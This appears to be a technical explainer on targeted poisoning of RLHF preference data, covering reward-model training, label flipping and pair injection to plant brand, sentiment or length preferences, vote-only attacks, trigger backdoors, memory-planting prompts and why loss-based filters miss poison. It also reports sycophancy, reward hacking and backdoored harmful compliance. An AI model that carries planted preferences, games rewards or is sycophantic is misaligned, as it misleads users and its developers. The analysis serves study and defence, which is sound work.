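# Poisoning reward models to promote a name, a sentiment or longer answers

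## How preference labels become rewards and rewards become behaviour

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Chatbot developers train reward models on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reward model poisoning, an attacker corrupts some of the comparisons so that the reward model gives high scores to answers that mention a brand, praise or criticise a cause, or are simply longer. The chatbot may then learn to write such answers.

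### From a label to a score

In an invented example, a user asks how to get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt. Answer A recommends cold water and diluted vinegar, and answer B recommends a hot wash, which tends to set the stain. An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up one preference pair.

The pair is useful only once there is a model that can answer questions. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers make it more helpful by giving it prompts with good answers and adjusting its parameters so that each token of those answers becomes more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to do this for InstructGPT,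 an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. All later training starts from the fine-tuned model, and the model being trained from this point on is called the policy.

Good answers cost money to produce, so some developers reuse the winning answers from preference pairs as fine-tuning examples. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this in its experiments on poisoned preference data. In this set-up, each winning answer enters training twice, once as an example to imitate and once as the winner of a comparison.

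The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next token, with one that outputs a single number r. To connect that number to the annotator's choice they use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%.

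Training then lowers the average loss over all the pairs in the dataset. The loss for this pair is −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), which is about 0.02 when the reward model puts A ahead by 4 points, 0.69 when the scores are level, and about 4.02 when B is ahead by 4. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. A pair that the model gets right by 4 points therefore pushes at 2% of full strength, and one that it gets wrong by 4 points pushes at 98%.

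The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about coffee stains would change none of the predictions, which is why OpenAI could shift InstructGPT's scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The label records which answer is better but not why, and *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) treats this limitation as basic to the method.

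Anthropic tested whether the scores behave like probabilities, using comparisons held back from training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted people's choices about as often as the formula implies, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. These results hold for answers like those in the training data, but the researchers found significant failures once training pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

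### From a score to behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one to show the user or to fine-tune the policy on. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds of this, each time drawing 32 answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the top-scoring answer to each.

Selecting answers by reward can change a model's output a lot, even without training. Suppose that 5% of the policy's answers contain numbered steps, and that the reward model always ranks such answers first. If the developer draws 32 answers and keeps the top-ranked one, the chance that the kept answer has numbered steps is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. The policy's parameters change only if the developer then trains on the selected answers.

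Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the starting model. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. For best-of-N, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives it as log N − (N − 1)/N. With N = 32 this is about 2.5, which means the selected answers are typically about twelve times as likely as before.

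Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes a small change to the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many recent projects use a relative of it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. In the PPO version of RLHF the policy maximises the average of

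r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_start(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is the drift penalty. If β (beta) is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23 points of reward.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the problem using a second, "gold" reward model to stand in for the true goal. As optimisation went on, the policy's training score kept rising, but its gold score eventually fell. In those experiments, the drift penalty allowed a higher training score for a given amount of drift but no measurable gain in the gold score. One set of training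 runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had no KL penalty, though those runs used checkable or rubric-graded tasks rather than a preference reward.

What would a policy look like that had reached the maximum of the PPO objective? The answer is known exactly:

π_best(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of A against B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's. If the reward model scores the cold-water answer one point above the hot wash, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 with β = 0.1. Real training may not reach these odds, but the formula shows how a modest difference in score can make the model almost certain to give the higher-scoring answer when the penalty is small.

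Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the same formula round. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap r(A) − r(B), and the Bradley-Terry loss can then do without a reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(π(A|x) / π_start(A|x)) − β × log(π(B|x) / π_start(B|x)))

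This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update makes the winning answer more probable and the losing one less, and the update is larger for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. DPO takes little compute because it doesn't require sampling new answers during training, so the policy learns directly from the text of the pairs. Under best-of-N or PPO, the pair about coffee stains reaches the policy only through the reward model, which has to generalize from that pair to answers that the policy writes itself, often on quite different subjects.

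### Where the pairs come from

Hired annotators supplied the pairs for the early systems. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, and crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Disagreement over labels is therefore common, even when every annotator is honest.

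Users' votes are cheaper. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company Nvidia took some of the preference data from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. AI judges are cheaper still, and Hahm and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rank answers in their experiments. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, made 125,000 pairs without a judge. They had a large model write one answer in each pair and a very small model write the other, and counted the large model's answer as better.

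Many developers do not collect pairs themselves. They download them, because, as Baumgärtner and colleagues point out, fresh labels are expensive. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, add that developers cannot always verify the integrity of data from third parties. Four public datasets come up again and again in the experiments on poisoning:

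- HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") is Anthropic's collection of crowdworker choices between two machine-written replies. Its base portion has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness portion the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counts as the better one.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has 385,563 pairs of human-written Reddit comments on 18 subjects, by the count in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Nobody labelled them by hand. A comment counts as better if it got more votes than the other without having been visible for longer, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains.
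- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has separate labels for which of two answers is more helpful and which is safer.
- UltraFeedback contains answers from a range of language models. GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 10, as *VPO* (2024) describes, and a widely used "binarized" version turns the scores into pairs.

Developers can also download a finished reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its preference reward from the public model Skywork-Reward-V2 and uses HH-RLHF only for prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of how training on one kind of task carries over to another, uses reward models from the same family. A flaw in the preference pairs used to train a popular reward model could affect projects whose developers never worked with those pairs.

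### Preference rewards in current training

Much of today's reinforcement learning needs no preference labels. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on a piece of code, and use the result as the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as now a standard stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy can find flaws more easily in a learned reward. It concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

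So developers tend to use the two kinds of reward together. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes using both in the same stage of training, with each answer sent to a checking program or a reward model depending on the task. Nvidia also trained a specialist model for chat, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final Super model learned from several specialists, and the chat specialist accounted for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. Closed laboratories publish less, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company's hired workers do.

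Some developers are moving away from Bradley-Terry reward models. Nvidia now uses generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before they give a score, and reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* that these generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped single-number reward models and had the policy grade answers against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. An attacker with access to a public preference dataset would probably have less influence over this method. Nvidia's generative models still learn from human preference data, so bad labels can still affect them.

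In the open Olmo 3 models, the preference stage is DPO, which comes before training on checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tracked how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled during DPO, and the checkable-reward training that followed did not bring it back down.

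## What counts as targeted reward poisoning

Nobody set out to make Olmo 3 sycophantic, so its sycophancy does not count as poisoning, however unwelcome it was. In targeted reward poisoning, someone plants a preference for a chosen feature of answers, the target attribute. An attack of this kind meets four conditions:

- Someone intends the change, and the developer who trains on the data has not agreed to it.
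- It works through preference data, which means verdicts on answers, whether they compare two answers or give a single one a thumbs-up.
- It raises the reward for the target attribute across ordinary prompts, the kind that people write without knowing about the attack.
- It leaves the general quality of the reward model and the chatbot largely intact.

The condition about preference data rules out training on checkable rewards, which offers no outside labels to corrupt, as Sanderson and colleagues point out. (They do mention an attack on decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate the answers.)

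The condition about quality separates these attacks from sabotage. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals. The OECD's summary of this taxonomy lists availability, integrity and privacy as the three properties an attacker may try to violate. Targeted reward poisoning violates integrity but leaves the chatbot available and useful. This helps the attacker, because few people would take product advice from an incoherent chatbot.

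### Measuring the preference

Suppose a researcher suspects that a reward model favours Lumo, an invented brand of detergent. It would be a poor test to compare all the answers that mention Lumo with all those that don't, because answers that name a product may also be more specific in other ways. A better test uses two versions of the same answer. One recommends "a mild detergent", the other recommends "a mild detergent such as Lumo", and the rest of the text is identical. Attribute preference is the share of these matched comparisons in which the version with the attribute scores higher:

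attribute preference = (number of prompts where r(x, y_with) > r(x, y_without)) / (number of prompts)

If a reward model trained on clean data scores the Lumo version higher for 45 prompts out of 100, and the suspect model does so for 90, the suspect model's attribute preference is 45 percentage points higher. The comparison needs a clean model as a baseline because a reward model may give higher scores to text with brand names even without an attack.

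The share measures how often the Lumo version wins but not by how much, so the average gap in score is also worth knowing. Even a small gap can matter, because with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 points would multiply the odds of the Lumo version by 2.7 if training reached its optimum.

Matching is easy for a name and harder for sentiment or length. The extra words in a longer answer may be useful to the reader. A researcher can pad the answer with repetition instead, but then the test measures a preference for padding, which may not be quite the same as a preference for length. Changing an answer's sentiment from praise to criticism can make a true answer false.

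### What falls outside the definition

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Sanderson and colleagues taught a reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests when a trigger was present. RankPoison is an attack that lengthens answers, and *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a version that worked only when the prompt began with a certain word. An advertiser would have little use for such an attack, since customers don't know the trigger word.

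The distinction is less clear when the trigger is a subject that people ask about anyway. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to train models to express an unprompted negative stance towards AI when the prompt was about AI. The paper classes this as a backdoor, but plenty of ordinary prompts are about AI. An attack on a company's reputation would look much the same, because a chatbot can hardly criticise the company in answers where it is irrelevant. A reasonable test is whether people would encounter the behaviour in normal use, without anyone deliberately triggering it. In this case they might not have seen it very often, because the models learned the preference in the poisoned pairs but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

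Random mistakes in the labels are not poisoning either. They weaken existing preferences but don't create new ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) contrasts this noise with an attacker who picks which comparisons to corrupt. If people prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, but annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random, A will win 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73% of the time. The reward model will then learn a reward gap of about 1 between them instead of 2. But if people don't care whether an answer names Lumo, each version will still win half the time. The paper also counts systematic differences between annotators as a source of noise. These are more worrying because they can all lean in one direction.

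Attackers can also corrupt the example answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced an early attack of this kind, AutoPoison. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary questions and work the word "McDonald's" into its answers. They then deleted that request, leaving only a normal question and a fluent answer that mentioned McDonald's. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of the 52,000 training examples this way. As the percentage rose, the trained models mentioned McDonald's more often, and larger models in the same family were more susceptible. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model put McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Answer quality hardly fell. In the largest model, poisoning 10% of the data lowered a score for how well answers fitted their questions from 0.68 to 0.66.

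AutoPoison has the same aim as targeted reward poisoning, but the data it poisons contains no comparisons between answers, so there is no reward to corrupt. The two kinds of attack overlap when a developer reuses the winning answers from preference pairs as demonstrations, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did.

In reward hacking, the policy exploits an unintended flaw in the reward. For example, it might learn to give confident answers because the reward model scores them highly whether or not they are right. A policy exploits a planted flaw in much the same way, so one can think of poisoning as reward hacking that somebody has arranged in advance.

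An attacker can use reinforcement learning to plant a brand preference without changing the reward function or the reinforcement learning data. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026), the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that an AI agent learns to call an outside tool that the attacker controls. The tool gives correct answers, so calling it earns a higher reward than the agent's own attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the calls more common. The attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 40–98% of the time on prompts like those in training and 13–30% of the time on others. The tool's answers during training can also give the agent a brand preference that persists when it no longer calls the tool.

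Finally, a prompt or a web page can make an assistant recommend a brand without changing the model. This influence lasts only as long as the text stays in the assistant's context or memory. A preference learned in training can affect everyone who uses the model.

### What an attacker may be able to do

Some attackers can only flip labels, swapping which answer in an existing pair counts as better. If no answer in the dataset mentions Lumo, flipping labels can't teach the reward model to favour it. Length is a much easier target, since two answers to the same prompt are rarely equally long. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says that flipping a label affects the trained policy less directly and less predictably than changing a numerical reward does.

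Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider an attack by the maker of the training software. TRL, an open-source library for RLHF, had more than 8 million downloads when they wrote. In the attack, a malicious platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs on a chosen topic and flips the labels on some or all of them. They tested a case in which a user wants to make a model less hateful and the platform works against this by flipping the labels on pairs that involve hate speech.

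The attack made the reward models less accurate. When the platform flipped a quarter of the hate speech pairs, one model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.7%, and when it flipped all of them, accuracy fell to 59.1%. A second model lost about one point in the first case and three in the second. A developer could easily overlook a loss of one or two points, because honest annotators often disagree. A loss of nearly seven points would be harder to miss, at least if the developer had a clean version to compare with.

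Other attackers can inject new pairs. They choose the prompt, both answers and the label, so they can promote a brand that the original data never mentions, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did in their experiments. An attacker could do this by contributing to a public dataset or by working as an annotator who writes answers as well as judging them. Researchers often assume that real attackers have this sort of access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which describes a poisoning attack on image generators, notes that companies crowdsource preference data on a large scale, but calls an attacker's access to the workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

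### When the attacker can only vote

Ordinary users have the least power, because they can choose a prompt and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't write the model's answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. The randomness matters because the attacker couldn't upvote a false statement that never appeared, and upvotes would have little effect on a model that always produced it. Strong models comply with the request. GPT-5, for example, gave the false statement 43% of the time.

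The researchers simulated the votes instead of attacking a real service. In the main experiments they used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 came from the attacker (a 10% poison rate) and 1,800 were ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, mostly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method similar to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. For comparison, they tested an attacker with privileged access, who could write false answers directly into the training data. The table gives the share of the trained model's answers that contained what the attacker wanted.

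| What the attacker promoted | Access | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Writes the data | 97% | 93% |
| An invented animal | Votes only | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Votes only | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Votes only | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Its general ability stayed about the same. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many subjects, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with privileged access, and around 60% after the attack with votes only.

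The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary conversation. The researchers had to poison 5,000 of the dataset's 10,000 examples to get the invented animal into open-ended answers, and it still appeared in only 16% of those answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that teaching a model a new concept is harder than making it favour something it can already do. If they are right, the code result may be the better guide to promoting brand names, praise and longer answers, since models already produce all three.

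Switching from KTO to DPO seems to have weakened the attack a lot. The paper reports 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. It calls these results comparable to the KTO results, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

It is unclear whether a single user could do this to a large chatbot. In a service that trains on a million votes, 200 votes would be only 0.02% of the data. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They found that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still produced a 73% success rate for false financial news on multiple-choice questions, but that poison rate, about 1%, is some fifty times higher than in the million-vote case. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that they could not test.

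Their results are better evidence of what voters can do than of targeted reward poisoning, because neither KTO nor DPO trains a separate reward model and a claim about one invented animal can come up in only a narrow range of conversations.

### Hard cases

An annotator who loves Lumo may sincerely believe that answers are better when they recommend it. The reward model would learn the same preference from this annotator's labels as from identical labels supplied by an attacker. One person's taste can affect a lot of data, since Anthropic's main crowdworkers each supplied about 4% of the comparisons on average. This is ordinary bias rather than poisoning, because the annotator did the job as asked and nobody planted the preference. The same is true when the model's own answers skew the preference data without an outside attacker, a case that Hahm and colleagues describe.

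The definition depends on a motive that doesn't appear in the data. Developers can measure the damage without knowing that motive, by measuring attribute preference. The motive matters more when they decide what to do next, because clearer instructions might be enough for a sincere annotator, but an attacker would ignore them.

Now suppose the maker of Lumo also runs a labelling business and hires only annotators who like its detergent. This is poisoning even though every annotator is honest, because the firm picked them to get the labels it wanted and the AI developer who buys the labels never agreed to this. It would not be poisoning if the AI developer owned Lumo and told the annotators to favour it, because a developer is entitled to decide what its own reward model rewards. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* mentions that the owners of a model could use its methods deliberately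 for advertising. Users might be no better off, but they would be complaining about undisclosed advertising, not an attack on the developer.

A coordinated voting campaign can be poisoning, depending on what the voters are asked to do. If Lumo's marketing department encourages its customers to use a chatbot and vote honestly, the votes come from an unrepresentative group, but they are still opinions about the answers. If it tells them to upvote every answer that names Lumo, good or bad, the campaign is poisoning, even if all the voters like the product. The votes alone might not show which happened, and the instructions to the voters would be much better evidence.

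### Real incidents

News searches covering 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case of targeted reward poisoning in a deployed model. The closest was an accident in which an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. Such votes can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought that the votes, along with other changes in the update, had probably amplified the sycophancy.

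Nobody had attacked the model, but the episode bears on how feasible an attack would be. It confirms that users' votes have fed into the reward of a very widely used chatbot, and shows that an unwanted shift can get through a company's checks. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

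Businesses already use simpler methods to try to get AI assistants to promote them. Over 60 days, researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies hid them behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. In a typical prompt, a company told the assistant to remember it as a trusted source. Microsoft noted that ready-made tools for this were freely available and that all the companies were legitimate businesses.

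Coordinated groups also publish false text in the hope that AI systems will pick it up. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community for data poisoning with 46,000 followers, and reports that misinformation of this kind once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Neither report involves preference data, but they show that some people have the motive and others are willing to coordinate.

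The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried targeted reward poisoning. Outsiders usually can't inspect the preference data behind a commercial chatbot, and a successful attack would leave a chatbot that still worked well but mentioned one brand slightly more often than it otherwise would.

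## Why a small share of pairs can move a reward

An attacker who adds 1,000 preference pairs to a dataset of 44,000 may be able to make a reward model strongly favour a brand name, but the same number of pairs would hardly affect its preference for longer answers. This is because very few of the original pairs compare an answer that names the brand with one that doesn't, whereas almost all of them compare a longer answer with a shorter one.

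### The best fit for one attribute

Suppose a reward model scores an answer's content and adds a bonus, w, if the answer has the target attribute. Suppose too that the two answers in each pair are equally good apart from the attribute. If both answers have it, or neither does, w cancels out of the gap between their scores, so the pair has no effect on w. If only one has it, the gap is w, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives sigmoid(w) as the probability that this answer wins.

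The training loss over the pairs that matter is

−wins × log sigmoid(w) − losses × log sigmoid(−w)

where "wins" and "losses" count how often the answer with the attribute won and lost. This total is lowest when sigmoid(w) equals the share of wins, and solving for w gives

w = ln(wins / losses)

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned a set of 43,835 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Suppose 40 of the original pairs compare an answer that names Lumo with one that doesn't, and the Lumo answer wins 20 times. Then w = ln(20/20) = 0, and the brand makes no difference to the score. If an attacker injects 1,000 pairs in which the Lumo answer wins, the count becomes 1,020 wins to 20 losses, and w rises to ln(51), or 3.9. Other things being equal, the reward model then gives the Lumo answer a 98% chance of winning. The injected pairs are only 2.2% of the enlarged dataset but 96% of the pairs that affect w.

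If the two answers differ in length in every clean pair and the longer one wins 59% of the time, w for length is 0.36. Adding 1,000 pairs in which the longer answer wins raises w to 0.40, and the predicted chance that the longer answer wins is still just under 60%. To raise w to 3.9, the attacker would have to inject about 890,000 such pairs, twenty times the size of the clean dataset.

The figure of 40 clean pairs is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the effect of 1,000 injected pairs for rarer and more common attributes, assuming that answers with the attribute win half of the clean pairs.

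| Clean pairs that differ in the attribute | w after 1,000 injected pairs | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.2 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 51% |

This calculation doesn't depend on the total size of the dataset. If the developer added a million clean pairs that never mentioned Lumo, w would stay at 3.9. But a larger dataset of the same kind would probably mention Lumo more often, and the attacker would then need more pairs.

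Flipping labels can require even fewer pairs than injecting new ones, because each flip removes a loss as well as adding a win. If the attacker flips 19 of Lumo's 20 losses, the count becomes 39 wins to 1 loss and w rises to 3.7. For length, 1,000 flips would raise w to 0.46, compared with 0.40 for 1,000 injected pairs.

### A label doesn't give a reason

Real answers differ in many ways, and the label doesn't record which difference mattered. Suppose an injected pair labels a cheerful answer recommending cold water and Lumo as better than a curt one recommending a hot wash. The advice, the tone or the brand could explain the preference. Training can't tell which from one pair, so it raises the weights of all the features that the preferred answer has and the other lacks.

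Over many pairs, differences that aren't consistently on the winning side tend to cancel out. If the attacker's 1,000 pairs cover laundry, holidays and tax returns, the more cheerful answer will win some and lose others. If both are equally likely, the typical gap between its wins and losses is about 32, the square root of 1,000. Lumo is on the winning side every time, so its gap is the full 1,000. The clean data also help the attacker, because thousands of clean pairs differ in tone and keep the weight on tone close to where it was, but only 40 do the same for Lumo.

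An attacker can strengthen this effect by keeping everything else similar. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model rewrite the winning answer from an existing pair to mention the target, and discarded rewrites more than 1.5 times as long as the original. They then set the rewrite against the original losing answer in most of their injected pairs for SHP and half of those for HH-RLHF.

That choice of opponent can weaken the attack, because an answer based on the original winner may deserve to win anyway. If the content of the injected winners already puts them 1 point ahead, and the content scores stay fixed, the best fit for Lumo's bonus falls from 3.9 to 3.0. If their content puts them 1 point behind, it rises to 4.9. Labels that look wrong therefore produce a larger bonus from the same number of pairs, but a developer who reads the data is more likely to notice them.

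### Promoting a single answer with 0.3% of the labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied attackers who can only flip labels. In their promotion attack, the attacker chooses one or more target answers and tries to make them outrank others. Formally, the attacker flips at most B labels so as to maximise

the sum, over all target answers c, of P(R(c) ≥ R(x))

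where R is the reward model that results from training on the flipped data and x is a random answer from the population that the target may have to compete with. A demotion attack minimises the same sum. Since the attacker can't see future competitors, the method uses answers from the dataset in their place. Wu and colleagues prove that this gives nearly the best possible attack if the sample of answers is large enough.

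Finding the best labels to flip is hard because each choice of flips leads to a different trained model. One family of methods estimates how a slight change in each label would alter the trained model, and therefore the gap between the target's score and the average score, then flips the labels with the largest estimated effect. These calculations are impractical for a reward model the size of a language model. The other family, called rank-by-distance, flips the pairs whose losing answer is most similar to the target. Similarity can mean closeness in the raw features, in the model's internal representation (its embedding) or in the score that a clean reward model gives.

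In the language-model experiment, the researchers used rank-by-distance on 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with its harmlessness labels. The reward model was a version of LLaMA-7B, and the target was the answer that a clean reward model had scored lowest in the dataset. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for a 100% success rate. The researchers ran this experiment once, whereas they ran the paper's other experiments five times each.

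The attack promoted one answer, which is much narrower than promoting every answer that names a brand. The dataset also made the attack unusually easy because, as Wu and colleagues explain, it has a limited set of prompts and answers, so many pairs contain answers identical or very similar to the target. Flipping those pairs changes most of the evidence about the target's score, much as 1,000 injected pairs would change most of the evidence about Lumo. The same mechanism applies to attributes, but the 0.3% figure doesn't. Even for a single target, the attack needed to flip 5% of the labels to reach 100% on Amazon product reviews, and the same share reached only about 50% on Atari games.

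The researchers also trained a policy on the poisoned reward, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. Without an attack, the policy chose that answer less than 1% of the time. It chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

None of the three defences tested on the language model had a significant effect at the 0.3% poison rate. One looked for statistical outliers among the pairs. Another trained a reward model, removed the pairs with the highest loss and trained again. The third, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. ALIBI did better on the Amazon data. When an attack flipped 10% of the labels there, ALIBI cut its success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

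The Lumo example suggests why removing high-loss pairs can fail. Once w reaches 3.9, each injected pair has a loss of about 0.02, because the reward model predicts its label almost perfectly. The 20 honest pairs in which the Lumo answer lost have a loss of about 4 each, so a developer who removed the highest-loss pairs would remove these first.

Wu and colleagues note that about 70 annotators labelled the full safety dataset, so four malicious ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. They think it would help to spread the labelling over more people and take a majority vote on each pair.

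### How many pairs an attacker needs

The main theoretical results on injected pairs come from Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker wants to produce a target policy by injecting as few pairs as possible. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write two answers with any desired difference in features.

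They construct a successful attack whose size depends on how strongly the clean data would pull the weights back once they had reached the attacker's target. When there is only one weight, the number of pairs is

w × (pull of the clean data at w) / 0.278

In the Lumo example, the pull at w = 3.9 is the number of wins the reward model predicts in the 40 clean pairs minus the number that occurred, or 39.2 − 20 = 19.2. The formula gives about 270 pairs instead of 1,000.

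An attacker needs fewer pairs if the pairs are milder. When one answer has the attribute in full and the other lacks it, the pair has little further effect once the reward model predicts the label with 98% confidence. If the answers differ by only a third as much, the model's confidence is about 78%, so the pair still has a sizeable effect. This method is hard to use with a brand name, which is either in an answer or not, but it might work for an attribute that comes in degrees, such as enthusiasm.

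Nika and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound that grows in proportion to the clean dataset. This is a number of pairs that is enough for the attack to succeed, and it can be far more than the attacker needs. For Lumo it comes to about 1.2 million pairs, because it assumes that every clean pair could work against the attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* is therefore too reassuring when it cites their work as showing that an attacker must add a number of pairs that scales linearly with the original data. The lower bound from Nika and colleagues, which covers DPO, subtracts the size of the clean dataset from the number of pairs needed. With a large dataset the result is often below zero, so it doesn't rule out an attack with any number of pairs.

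Label flips call for a different analysis, since the attacker has to work with the answers already in the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* examines them for log-linear DPO, in which the policy's preference between two answers depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Its central result is that flipping a label shifts the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the weights) by the same amount whatever the current policy is:

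shift = β × (features of the original winner − features of the original loser)

Here the gradient is that of the loss, so training moves the weights the opposite way, towards the original loser.

A pair pushes the model towards the labelled winner, and the size of the push equals the probability that the model gives to the labelled loser. If the model gives the winner a 98% chance, flipping the label turns a 2% push for that answer into a 98% push against it. If the model gives the winner a 50% chance, the flip turns a 50% push for it into a 50% push against it. The total change is 100 percentage points in both cases.

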